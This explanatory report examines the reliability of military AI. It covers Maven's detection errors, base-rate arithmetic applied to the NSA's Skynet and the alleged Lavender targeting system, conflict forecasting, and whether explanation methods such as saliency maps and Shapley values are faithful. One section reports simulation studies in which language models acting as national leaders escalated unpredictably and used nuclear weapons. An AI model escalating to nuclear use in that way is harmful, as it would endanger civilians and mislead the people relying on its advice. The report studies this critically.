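D'Amour and colleagues found that calibration can be underspecified too. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values at the final stage of training. The calibration of the two networks they compared was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data but markedly different for a fifth type absent from that data. A hospital or an air force that changed its cameras could not have predicted the new calibration from the old.

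### Maven's accuracy

In a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent or lower in snow. Those figures describe models of that time, many of which the companies behind Maven have since replaced or retrained.

Manson's 2026 book reports that models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It also reports that in 2021 and 2022 developers cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre there long after its introduction. At that rate, an area of ten kilometres by ten would have 1,000 false detections. The harm they could do depends partly on how many real targets are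 in the same area.

The early errors were cruder. In 2017 algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and the next year in Afghanistan they mistook rocks for buildings. But a model can also detect what people miss. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When staff later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is only one clip, but the software could make an attack safer for civilians if it worked as well elsewhere.

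The most recent figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, which says that a detection system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets. It also says that the system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, twice the number that a Ukrainian official gave in 2025. The ministry does not say how it tested the system or how often it flags something that is not a target. Without that false-alarm rate, the 70 percent figure does not show whether the system is useful, because a detector that flagged every object would find every target. It is also unclear how anyone could know the total number of targets. If people counted them by watching the same video, the total would leave out any tank that both they and the software missed.

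Maven's 60 percent and Ukraine's 70 percent can't be read as a trend. The Maven figure comes from Bloomberg's comparison on identifying tanks, while Ukraine's covers many kinds of target in a different force's video.

### Retraining and pretrained models

The most direct response to distribution shift is to retrain the model on examples from the new conditions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview by Bateman and Manson (2026), Manson says that Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US staff gathered more satellite imagery and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find vehicles that the Americans could report to the Ukrainians.

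Manson gives no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining. A detector trained on a column of tanks on a road might do badly with a single tank under trees. The US Army has practised this kind of adaptation, and ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* quotes a divisional commander who said his soldiers had spent a week training models to recognise tanks. A week is a long time at the start of a campaign as fast as the one in Iran. Each retrained version is also a new model, so a successful test of the old version does not show that the new one is reliable.

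Transfer learning reduces the number of new examples needed for retraining. Developers first train a network on a large collection of ordinary photographs, which gives it filters for edges, curves and textures. They then train it further on a small military collection. In the small launcher detector, they could keep all three layers of filters fixed and adjust only the 128 final weights and one constant, which is 129 parameters instead of 92,801. With so few parameters to adjust, the network is less likely to overfit the 40 photographs.

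In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the BiT network was right about twice as often as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, partly because of its pretraining and partly because of its size. But its copies still disagreed on a quarter of those images, and the retinal networks with unpredictable calibration had also been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Pretraining gives a network general visual features, but it does not provide examples of a new missile or the 299 launchers that a tester would need.

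A user can ask a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text to name a vehicle without first training it for the task. Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Accelerating Insertion of Warfighting Capability using GenAI based Identification of Military Vehicles* (2024) propose this use. In one slide's example, a soldier shows the system a vehicle and asks what it is, whether it is friend or foe, and how to destroy it. The example answer is "T-90 tank", a Russian vehicle. The slide does not measure accuracy.

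Such a model's training data probably includes many internet photographs of T-90s, taken from ground level at parades and exhibitions. It will include far fewer infrared images taken from above, and perhaps no images of a weapon that an enemy has kept secret. Testing is also difficult because the training data may include the test photographs. Manson said in March 2026 that the language models in Maven were speeding up decisions about targets, not finding targets in imagery.

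### Synthetic images

Developers can also generate artificial images from real ones, and Defense One reported in 2021 that researchers were increasingly relying on this. Software might take a three-dimensional model of a launcher and render it from many angles, in snow, at dusk or half hidden by trees. Artificial near-vertical views might have helped the Air Force program. Labelling the images takes almost no work, since the software already has a record of what it drew and where.

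Synthetic images can vary only in ways that their designers thought of and could simulate. If few designers expected to see tanks without turrets, for example, the images would rarely include them. Fifty thousand pictures rendered from one three-dimensional model still show only one type of launcher, with any mistakes the designers made about its shape, paint or heat. A network can overfit to those mistakes just as it can overfit to a dent on a real launcher.

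Synthetic images are a much weaker substitute for real ones in testing than in training. If a detector makes no errors in three thousand trials on rendered launchers, the upper bound on its error rate for rendered launchers is 0.1 percent. To apply that bound to real launchers, the tester needs real images to show that the detector behaves the same way on both. A modest collection of real launcher images is therefore usually more useful for testing than for training, where synthetic images can partly replace it.

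### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine can offer more real images than any army at peace can collect. On 12 March 2026, its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone software on millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using a separate platform to train and validate models (Hubina, 2026, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*). The platform's data include visual and thermal images of aerial targets.

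Britain became the first foreign state to get access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform with the 5 million labelled frames, under an agreement signed on 24 August. According to the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors collected the data, which cover tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Much of the interest is in drones, but a defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

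Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises the data it shares for AI training and releases them after a delay to protect troops who are still fighting. Companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the underlying collection. These precautions are sensible in wartime, but the delay can leave the data outdated when vehicles and camouflage change quickly. The ban on downloads could also make it harder for outside investigators to examine the examples behind a faulty model, unless Ukraine gave them access.

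The collection could greatly reduce the shortage of images of Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain, for both training and testing. It would help less in a war elsewhere, as the drop in Maven's success rate between Afghanistan and the Philippines suggests. The published lists of its contents name only military objects. A detector also needs labelled examples of tractors, buses and ambulances to avoid flagging them, and neither government has said how many the collection contains.

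The United States has collected its own data for a possible war with China. One defence official told Manson that the US was "basically watching" the Chinese military all the time to get training data. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on a huge number of images of Chinese vessels. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on these drones had not succeeded. She attributed this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, problems that more images would not solve.

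Manson also reports an argument that armed forces could accept a less accurate model at sea, because if civilian ships have had time to leave a declared war zone, almost everything left in it is an enemy vessel. Reliability would then depend less on the detector and more on whether civilians had left, which someone would still have to check.

### Wrong labels and stale records

An army with millions of examples may have labelled many of them wrongly. If labellers identified tanks only as well as the soldiers in Bloomberg's comparison, they would get about one tank in six wrong. They may do better, since they can take their time and consult other intelligence. But when the same mistake appears in both the training and test sets, a model that reproduces it scores as correct. Having two people label each image helps only if they make different mistakes, and a good decoy could fool both.

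Some errors come from data that were once correct but are now out of date. A detector may recognise a building correctly while the target database still lists it as a barracks, five years after it became a clinic. Another 10,000 labelled images of barracks and clinics would not correct this error, because the fault is in the record for one place. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how the US military missed a note identifying the target in Minab as a school. More images would not have helped there either.

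Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person. This could work without new training data for a clinic that appears on a public map, but it would miss a family that has moved into an empty barracks, because the map will not show them.

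## What happens when the thing to be predicted is rare?

Few vehicles on a road are missile launchers, and hardly any phone users carry messages for a terrorist group. When a system searches a large population for something this rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it misjudges only a small share of cases. An officer who sees a flagged name therefore needs to know the system's positive predictive value, which is the share of its flags that are correct.

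### From error rates to wrong flags

Three numbers determine the positive predictive value. The base rate, b, is the share of the population that are real targets. The detection rate, d, is the share of real targets that the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else that it flags. In a population of N people:

1. N × b people are real targets, and the system flags N × b × d of them.
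2. N × (1 − b) people are not targets, and the system flags N × (1 − b) × f of them by mistake.
3. The positive predictive value is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. N cancels out, which leaves bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 500 of 1,000,000 people are real targets, and the system finds 90 percent of them with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It correctly flags 450 targets, but it also flags 9,995 of the other 999,500 people. Only about 4 percent of the 10,445 flags are correct.

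| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | 100 | 82% |

For half of its flags to be right, this system could wrongly flag only about one in every 2,200 people who are not targets.

An officer could easily misread the 1 percent as the chance that a flag is wrong. The 9,995 people wrongly flagged are 1 percent of those who are not targets, but 96 percent of everyone flagged. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.95 percent of the million people correctly, compared with 99 percent for this system.

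The positive predictive value also changes when the same system is used on a different population. Suppose its developers test it on 1,000 targets and 1,000 other people. It flags 900 of the targets and 10 of the others, so 99 percent of its flags are right. A commander who relied on that result in the city of a million would expect one flag in a hundred to be wrong, but 96 in a hundred would be.

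### Skynet's search for couriers

The June 2012 NSA slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) describe a search of this kind in unusual detail. The agency's analysts had phone records for a few known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, covering seven phone number and SIM card pairs. They used 80 features of calls and travel to look for similar behaviour among about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

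To test a model, the analysts held out one courier, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the held-out courier. They compared the couriers' scores with those of 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. They then set the threshold so that the model missed half the couriers and counted how many random phones scored above it.

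Their simplest model averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones whose features were close to that average. They then tried a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different random parts of the data and combines their votes. Finally, they gave the forest more training examples by collecting phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

| Model and training data | False-positive rate when missing half the couriers | Phones already under surveillance among the 500 highest scores |
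| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | not reported |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

A false positive rate of 0.008 percent is eight wrong flags among the 100,000 random phones. Among 55 million phones, that rate would produce 4,400 wrong flags, and the earlier rate of 0.18 percent would produce 99,000. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were, and the NSA probably did not know either, so the positive predictive value can only be calculated by assuming a number of couriers.

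| Couriers assumed among 55 million phones | Share of flags that are right at 0.18% | Share of flags that are right at 0.008% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4% | 50% |

The error rates are also uncertain. Eight false alarms in 100,000 phones are consistent with a true rate that would produce anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 wrong flags in the full population. The detection rate is even less certain because it is based on only seven couriers. If a model finds four of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. Some of the eight apparent false alarms may also have been correct, since a few of the random phones could have belonged to real couriers.

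The added training examples may have taught the model what the analysts already thought was suspicious, because the analysts kept only phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and travel was one of the features the model used to recognise couriers. The model's top 500 phones included 21 that were already under surveillance. This does not show that the model was right, because surveillance means only that somebody suspected the owner, but the analysts took it as a sign that they were "on the right track". The slides do not establish how many of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

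One mistake seems to have been near the top of the list. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a reporter for Al Jazeera. The NSA's records noted his employer but also listed him as a member of a terrorist group, which he has denied. A journalist who meets militants has to travel to the same places as their couriers and may take similar care with phones. Adding more random phones to the training data would not help a model tell the two apart, because very few of those phones would belong to such journalists.

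### Can a score just open an inquiry?

In a report by Ars Technica, Patrick Ball, a data scientist who investigates human rights abuses, strongly criticised Skynet's use of machine learning, partly because the model was trained and tested on so few known terrorists. Simply Statistics' *Autonomous killing machines won't look like the Terminator* (2015) similarly argued that the error rates of programmes that pick out people from metadata are probably unreliable because there are so few true positives.

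Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that critics did not know whether, or how, anyone had used Skynet's results to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls this reply helpful and says the US is unlikely to have selected targets from such scores alone and more likely to have used them as one source of intelligence among several. Another set of NSA slides, ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), supports this view by describing automated analysis followed by "analytic triage", or sorting by people.

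If a score is used only to open an inquiry, a low positive predictive value can be acceptable. In the example of a million people, a flag raises the chance that a person is a target from 0.05 percent to about 4 percent, and investigators have to look into 10,445 people instead of a million. Suppose they then apply a second check that also detects 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It keeps 405 of the 450 targets and 100 of the 9,995 others, so about 80 percent of the people still flagged are targets.

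This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if the investigators look at the same phone records. An informant who has met the person would be a more useful check, unless the informant named him because investigators were already asking about him. The inquiry can also do harm, because it puts thousands of innocent people under closer surveillance.

Robbins convincingly rebuts the claim that the slides prove the US killed people on the basis of a score. The slides describe an experiment and do not connect any phone in it to a strike. But the rebuttal depends on what happened during the later checks, which the NSA has not published.

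### The allegations about Lavender

The dispute over Lavender is about whether staff skipped those later checks. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said Lavender was trained on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

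The magazine gives examples of such characteristics from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, so Lavender's inputs may have differed.

According to the officers, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred flagged people by hand and found that the system was right about 90 percent of them. The army approved its general use, and staff no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior militant, making sure the target was a man. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. The officers also said that the air force struck many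 of the men at home, often with unguided bombs, and that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also says that analysts must examine every target independently, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike, and that there was no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

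None of the six officers was named, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts. The evidence that the military had a tool that scored people is stronger. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said the military had used it in Gaza in May 2021, that his staff set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a militant, unless he was describing a different system that the military had since dropped. But the lecture does not show how carefully staff checked names in October 2023.

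Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both sides may be partly right, because the military described what the tools were designed to do and the officers described how staff used them under pressure. A former military lawyer replied that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too much, and that the same facts could fit a military using technology to comply with the law. Records of who checked each name, and against what evidence, could help settle the question, but the military has not published any.

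### Ninety percent of what?

Even if the officers' figure is correct, "90 percent accurate" could describe very different systems. Suppose 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants.

| Possible meaning of "90 percent" | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 90% of the people flagged are militants | Of 37,000 people flagged, 3,700 are not militants |
| The system flags 90% of militants | It flags 36,000 militants and an unknown number of other people |
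| The system is right about 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else | It flags 36,000 militants and 226,000 other people |

The last meaning is impossible if the system flagged only 37,000 people. The reported check also supports the first meaning, because the staff took their sample from people whom Lavender had already flagged. If so, 90 percent is an estimate of the positive predictive value. To reach that value, Lavender would have to flag only about 0.16 percent of the people who were not militants. Skynet's first random forest had a similar false-positive rate, but most of its flags were probably wrong. A larger share of Lavender's flags could be correct because militants would make up nearly 2 percent of Gaza's population in this example, while 1,000 couriers would account for 0.002 percent of Skynet's phones.

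The sample size is a fairly minor problem. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 right, the true share of correct names would probably be between 86 and 93 percent, which would mean about 2,600 to 5,200 wrong names out of 37,000.

The staff's definition of a correct result matters more. +972 Magazine first describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", but later says that 10 percent of the people flagged were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data for "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct result.

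They also needed a source for the truth about each person. If they relied on the same phone data as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. The officers said the system sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Someone checking only the phone's history could miss the second kind of error.

The 90 percent figure also applied only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. The officers said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Suppose the sample came from 20,000 people with high scores, 90 percent of whom were militants, and the army later added 17,000 people with lower scores, 60 percent of whom were militants. Of the 37,000 people then on the list, 28,200 (76 percent) would be militants and 8,800 would be there by mistake. RUSI's *The Israel Defense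 Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

Finally, a strike can be aimed at the wrong person even when the name is correct. If a militant has given his phone to his son, software that follows the phone would locate the son instead. If 90 percent of the names were right and, independently, the phone was with the named person 90 percent of the time, only 81 percent of the strikes would be aimed at a militant's actual location. None of these figures accounts for other people in the house being struck.

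### Why wars are hard to learn from

A commander may also want software to predict whether a war will start, or how an enemy will respond to an attack. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such events with the weather, which follows well-understood physical laws and provides enormous quantities of measurements. Even so, weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. A model can learn from "hundreds at most" of past uprisings, however many news reports and social media posts cover them.

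Suppose a model examines 190 countries every month for signs of a new war, and two new wars begin each year. If it detects 80 percent of them with a false-positive rate of 2 percent, it gives fewer than two correct warnings a year and about 46 false ones. Testing it is also slow, because ten years would provide only 20 wars. Even if the model detected all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 percent, by the calculation in the previous section. Governments, weapons and alliances would also have changed over those ten years, so the early cases might be a poor guide to the next war.

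Probasco and colleagues recommend that a system report what happened in similar past cases instead of making a prediction. It might show that unrest followed in 90 percent of the cases in which analysts had observed certain signs, rather than a "90% chance of an uprising". This makes it easier to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to almost 100 percent. Users also need to avoid reversing the figure. If 90 percent of uprisings followed a rise in food prices, that does not mean 90 percent of rises in food prices lead to uprisings.

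Combining wars from different periods produces more examples, but they may not be examples of the same thing. Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that there is no universal scale of military success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model trained to predict one of these would not necessarily predict the others. In Libya in 2011, a model could have correctly predicted NATO's victory but missed the country's collapse afterwards.

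Renic's argument is strongest against a single percentage for "success". It is weaker against a narrower forecast, such as whether a city will change hands within a month, because people can agree afterwards on whether that happened. He also accepts that people have a dismal record of predicting wars. Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. A model could therefore be useful without being very good, but to show this, somebody would have to compare its forecasts with those of experts on the same cases.

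### A forecasting competition

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, a project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, describes the project's competition to forecast how many people would die in fighting each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams submitted their forecasts before the period began, so they could not adjust their models to fit the results. They could forecast deaths for whole countries or for 13,110 squares of land in Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 kilometres wide at the equator.

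Each forecast was a set of probabilities for different numbers of deaths. The organisers' main score penalises a forecast for placing probability far from the actual number, so a lower total is better. If a team puts all its probability on a single number, the penalty is the difference between that number and the true one. Forecasting 10 deaths when 25 people die adds 15 points to the score.

The rarity of violence affects this score too. Suppose people die in fighting in 130 of the 13,110 squares in a given month. A forecast of zero deaths everywhere would receive no penalty in 99 percent of the squares, although it would be useless as a warning. The score does penalise such a forecast heavily for missing a major battle. But a model can still score well by predicting that current wars will continue and that peaceful places will stay peaceful. To test whether it can predict new wars, the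 organisers would have to score it separately on places without recent fighting, where there are few new wars to count.

A competition like this can show which model best forecasts recorded deaths in a single year, but not whether an attack would succeed or how many people would have died if a government had acted differently. If a warning leads a government to prevent a war, the forecast will look like a false alarm.

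### Language models in simulated crises

Simulated crises seem to solve the shortage of cases, because researchers can run them as often as they like. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the governments of eight fictional countries. Over 14 simulated days, each model chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiations to a nuclear attack, while another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

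Developers have since replaced those models, but the newer ones are not clearly more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. The two studies used different rules and scenarios, so the difference in their results does not show that newer models are more aggressive.

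These simulations measure how the models behave in the researchers' games, which is useful to know before a headquarters uses one for advice. They cannot show whether the models can predict a real crisis, because a fictional crisis has no true outcome to compare with the prediction. Running the same scenario 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of what the model does in that scenario but adds no real crises to the record. The results may also change with the wording of the instructions, or with a list of options that makes force easier to choose than delay.

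Historical crises have known outcomes to test the models against, but the models' training data probably includes accounts of them. A model that predicts that the Soviet Union will withdraw its missiles from Cuba in 1962 may only be repeating those accounts. Researchers can change the names and dates, but a model may still identify the crisis from other details. A fairer test would be to record the models' forecasts of future crises before anyone knows how they end, as VIEWS does with conflict deaths, but it would take years for enough crises to occur to score the forecasts.

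## How far can explanation methods open a black-box model?

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. When the decision tree described earlier misclassified a lorry carrying a water pipe as a launcher, the answers to its three questions were the reasons for the mistake. With a neural network, engineers usually keep the black-box model and run another procedure afterwards to explain its output. The resulting post hoc explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and it can be unfaithful even when the model classifies the vehicle correctly.

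### Highlighting parts of an image

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly affected the model's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. For the small launcher detector, the computer would calculate 4,096 gradient values, one per pixel, and display them as a heat map over the vehicle.

Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes. If a row of wheels and a launch tube would each be enough for a high score, a small change to either may hardly affect the score, and the map may show neither. A variant called integrated gradients starts from a baseline, often an all-black image, and fades in the real image step by step. The software averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Because a black pixel in the real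 image doesn't differ from a black baseline, it always gets zero credit, so the map could not show that the detector relied on a completely dark shadow.

Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which produces sharper pictures. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of filters instead of the pixels and produces coarser ones.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, doesn't look inside the network at all. It builds a local surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates the black box for cases close to the one in question. For the lorry with the pipe, it would work like this:

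1. The software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, such as the pipe, the cab and the road.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the detector on every copy and records the score.
4. It fits a formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch. Copies closer to the original count for more, and the formula may use only a few patches, perhaps ten.

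In step 4 the software looks for the weights that minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². Here f(z) is the detector's score for an altered copy z, g(z) is the formula's prediction, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original.

Suppose the pipe gets a weight of 0.6 and no other patch gets more than 0.1. The analyst has evidence that the pipe caused the high score, and can warn colleagues about other lorries carrying pipes. LIME also only requires running the model, so a contractor could keep the parameters secret.

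The formula adds up weights, so it poorly describes a detector that responds only to wheels and a shadow together. Greying out patches also can't reveal a feature that is spread over the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A detector that relied on haze or on one camera's tint would present the same problem.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

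Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide a score among its inputs. Suppose a ranking tool uses a person's phone contacts and location record, and gives these scores:

| Records available to the model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Phone contacts only | 0.30 |
| Location only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

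Together the two records raise the score by 0.70, but the contribution of each depends on which one comes first. If the contacts come first, they raise the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If they come after the location, they raise it from 0.20 to 0.80, a gain of 0.60. The Shapley value of the contacts is the average of these gains, 0.40. The location adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The two values add up to the total gain of 0.70.

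For input i among n inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, which gives the simple averages above. The NSA's Skynet model used 80 features, which can form about a trillion trillion sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample for models of that size.

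Giving the two orders equal weight is a convention. On their own, the contacts add 0.20 and the location adds 0.10. The other 0.40 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. Most models cannot leave an input blank, so to run the model "without location", the software has to substitute a value, such as an average or random location. The choice of substitute can change the result.

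Now suppose the location record is false. It places the man at a militant's house, but he had lent his phone to a cousin that week. The model receives the same inputs and produces the same scores, so the location still gets 0.30. The explanation correctly shows that the record raised the score. The analyst could learn that the man was somewhere else only from a separate source, such as a witness or a camera.

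The table shows that without the location record the man's score would be 0.30. An analyst who learns that the record is false might instead subtract its Shapley value, 0.30, from 0.80 and get 0.50. If the threshold for a flag is 0.50, this mistake would keep the man on the list. The subtraction gives the wrong score because the Shapley value averages the record's effect over both orders, while the analyst needs the effect of removing that one record from a complete file.

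### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would reverse the output. For the man with the lent phone, the explanation could be that the tool would not have flagged him without the location record. This is exactly true of the model, because the software removed the record and ran the model again, and it gives the analyst a record to check. But removing the phone contacts would also have prevented the flag, by lowering his score to 0.20. The flag therefore has at least two counterfactual explanations, and an interface that shows only one may draw attention away from the other.

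Counterfactual explanations are harder to use with images. The smallest change that reverses a detector's output may be a faint speckle across hundreds of pixels that doesn't correspond to any part of the vehicle. Painting out a recognizable object, such as a pipe, changes the image more but is more informative.

Software can also explain an output by showing similar cases. For the launcher detector, it could take the 128 numbers that the network calculates just before the final score and find the training images with the closest numbers. If the three nearest images labelled "launcher" all show lorries with pipes, the analyst has probably found a labelling mistake. But two images can have close numbers because both vehicles stand on dirt tracks. And if all 40 training photographs show the same two launchers, the software will always retrieve one of those two.

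A more elaborate method selects the examples that would best teach a user how the model decides. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes how Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used it on scans of collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. Radiologists shown the examples could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. That is a success for someone testing the algorithm, but a doctor treating a patient needs to know whether the lung has collapsed.

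### Testing whether explanations are faithful

A neat outline of a vehicle is a poor reason for an analyst to trust a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The edge detector uses no trained model, so its pictures cannot explain how a model reached its output.

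The researchers designed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the maps at each stage. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network could only guess at the labels of new images. If its map is the same as that of a network trained on the correct labels, the map does not depend on any real relationship between images and labels.

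Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. The result for integrated gradients depended on the measurement. When the researchers counted whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the last layers were random. But in the map for one photograph, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers, so a person looking at the map could have taken it for a genuine explanation.

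Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test images might have caused some of the failures. If a photograph contains one object in the centre, a random network and a trained one may both respond most strongly to that object, in which case similar maps would be correct. They built tasks with known right answers. In one, each image joined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

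Yona and Greenfeld's reply shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, which the original results had seemed to rule out. The reply is less reassuring for an analyst whose picture shows one vehicle in the middle of the frame. If a trained network and a random network produce the same map for that picture, the map is not evidence that the detector learned anything about launchers, even if it highlights the right place. They conclude that the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

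*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of any complete and linear attribution method may do no better than random guessing when asked how the output would respond to a change in one input. A method is complete if the credits it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if an input that does not interact with others gets the credit it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of calculating Shapley values, have both properties.

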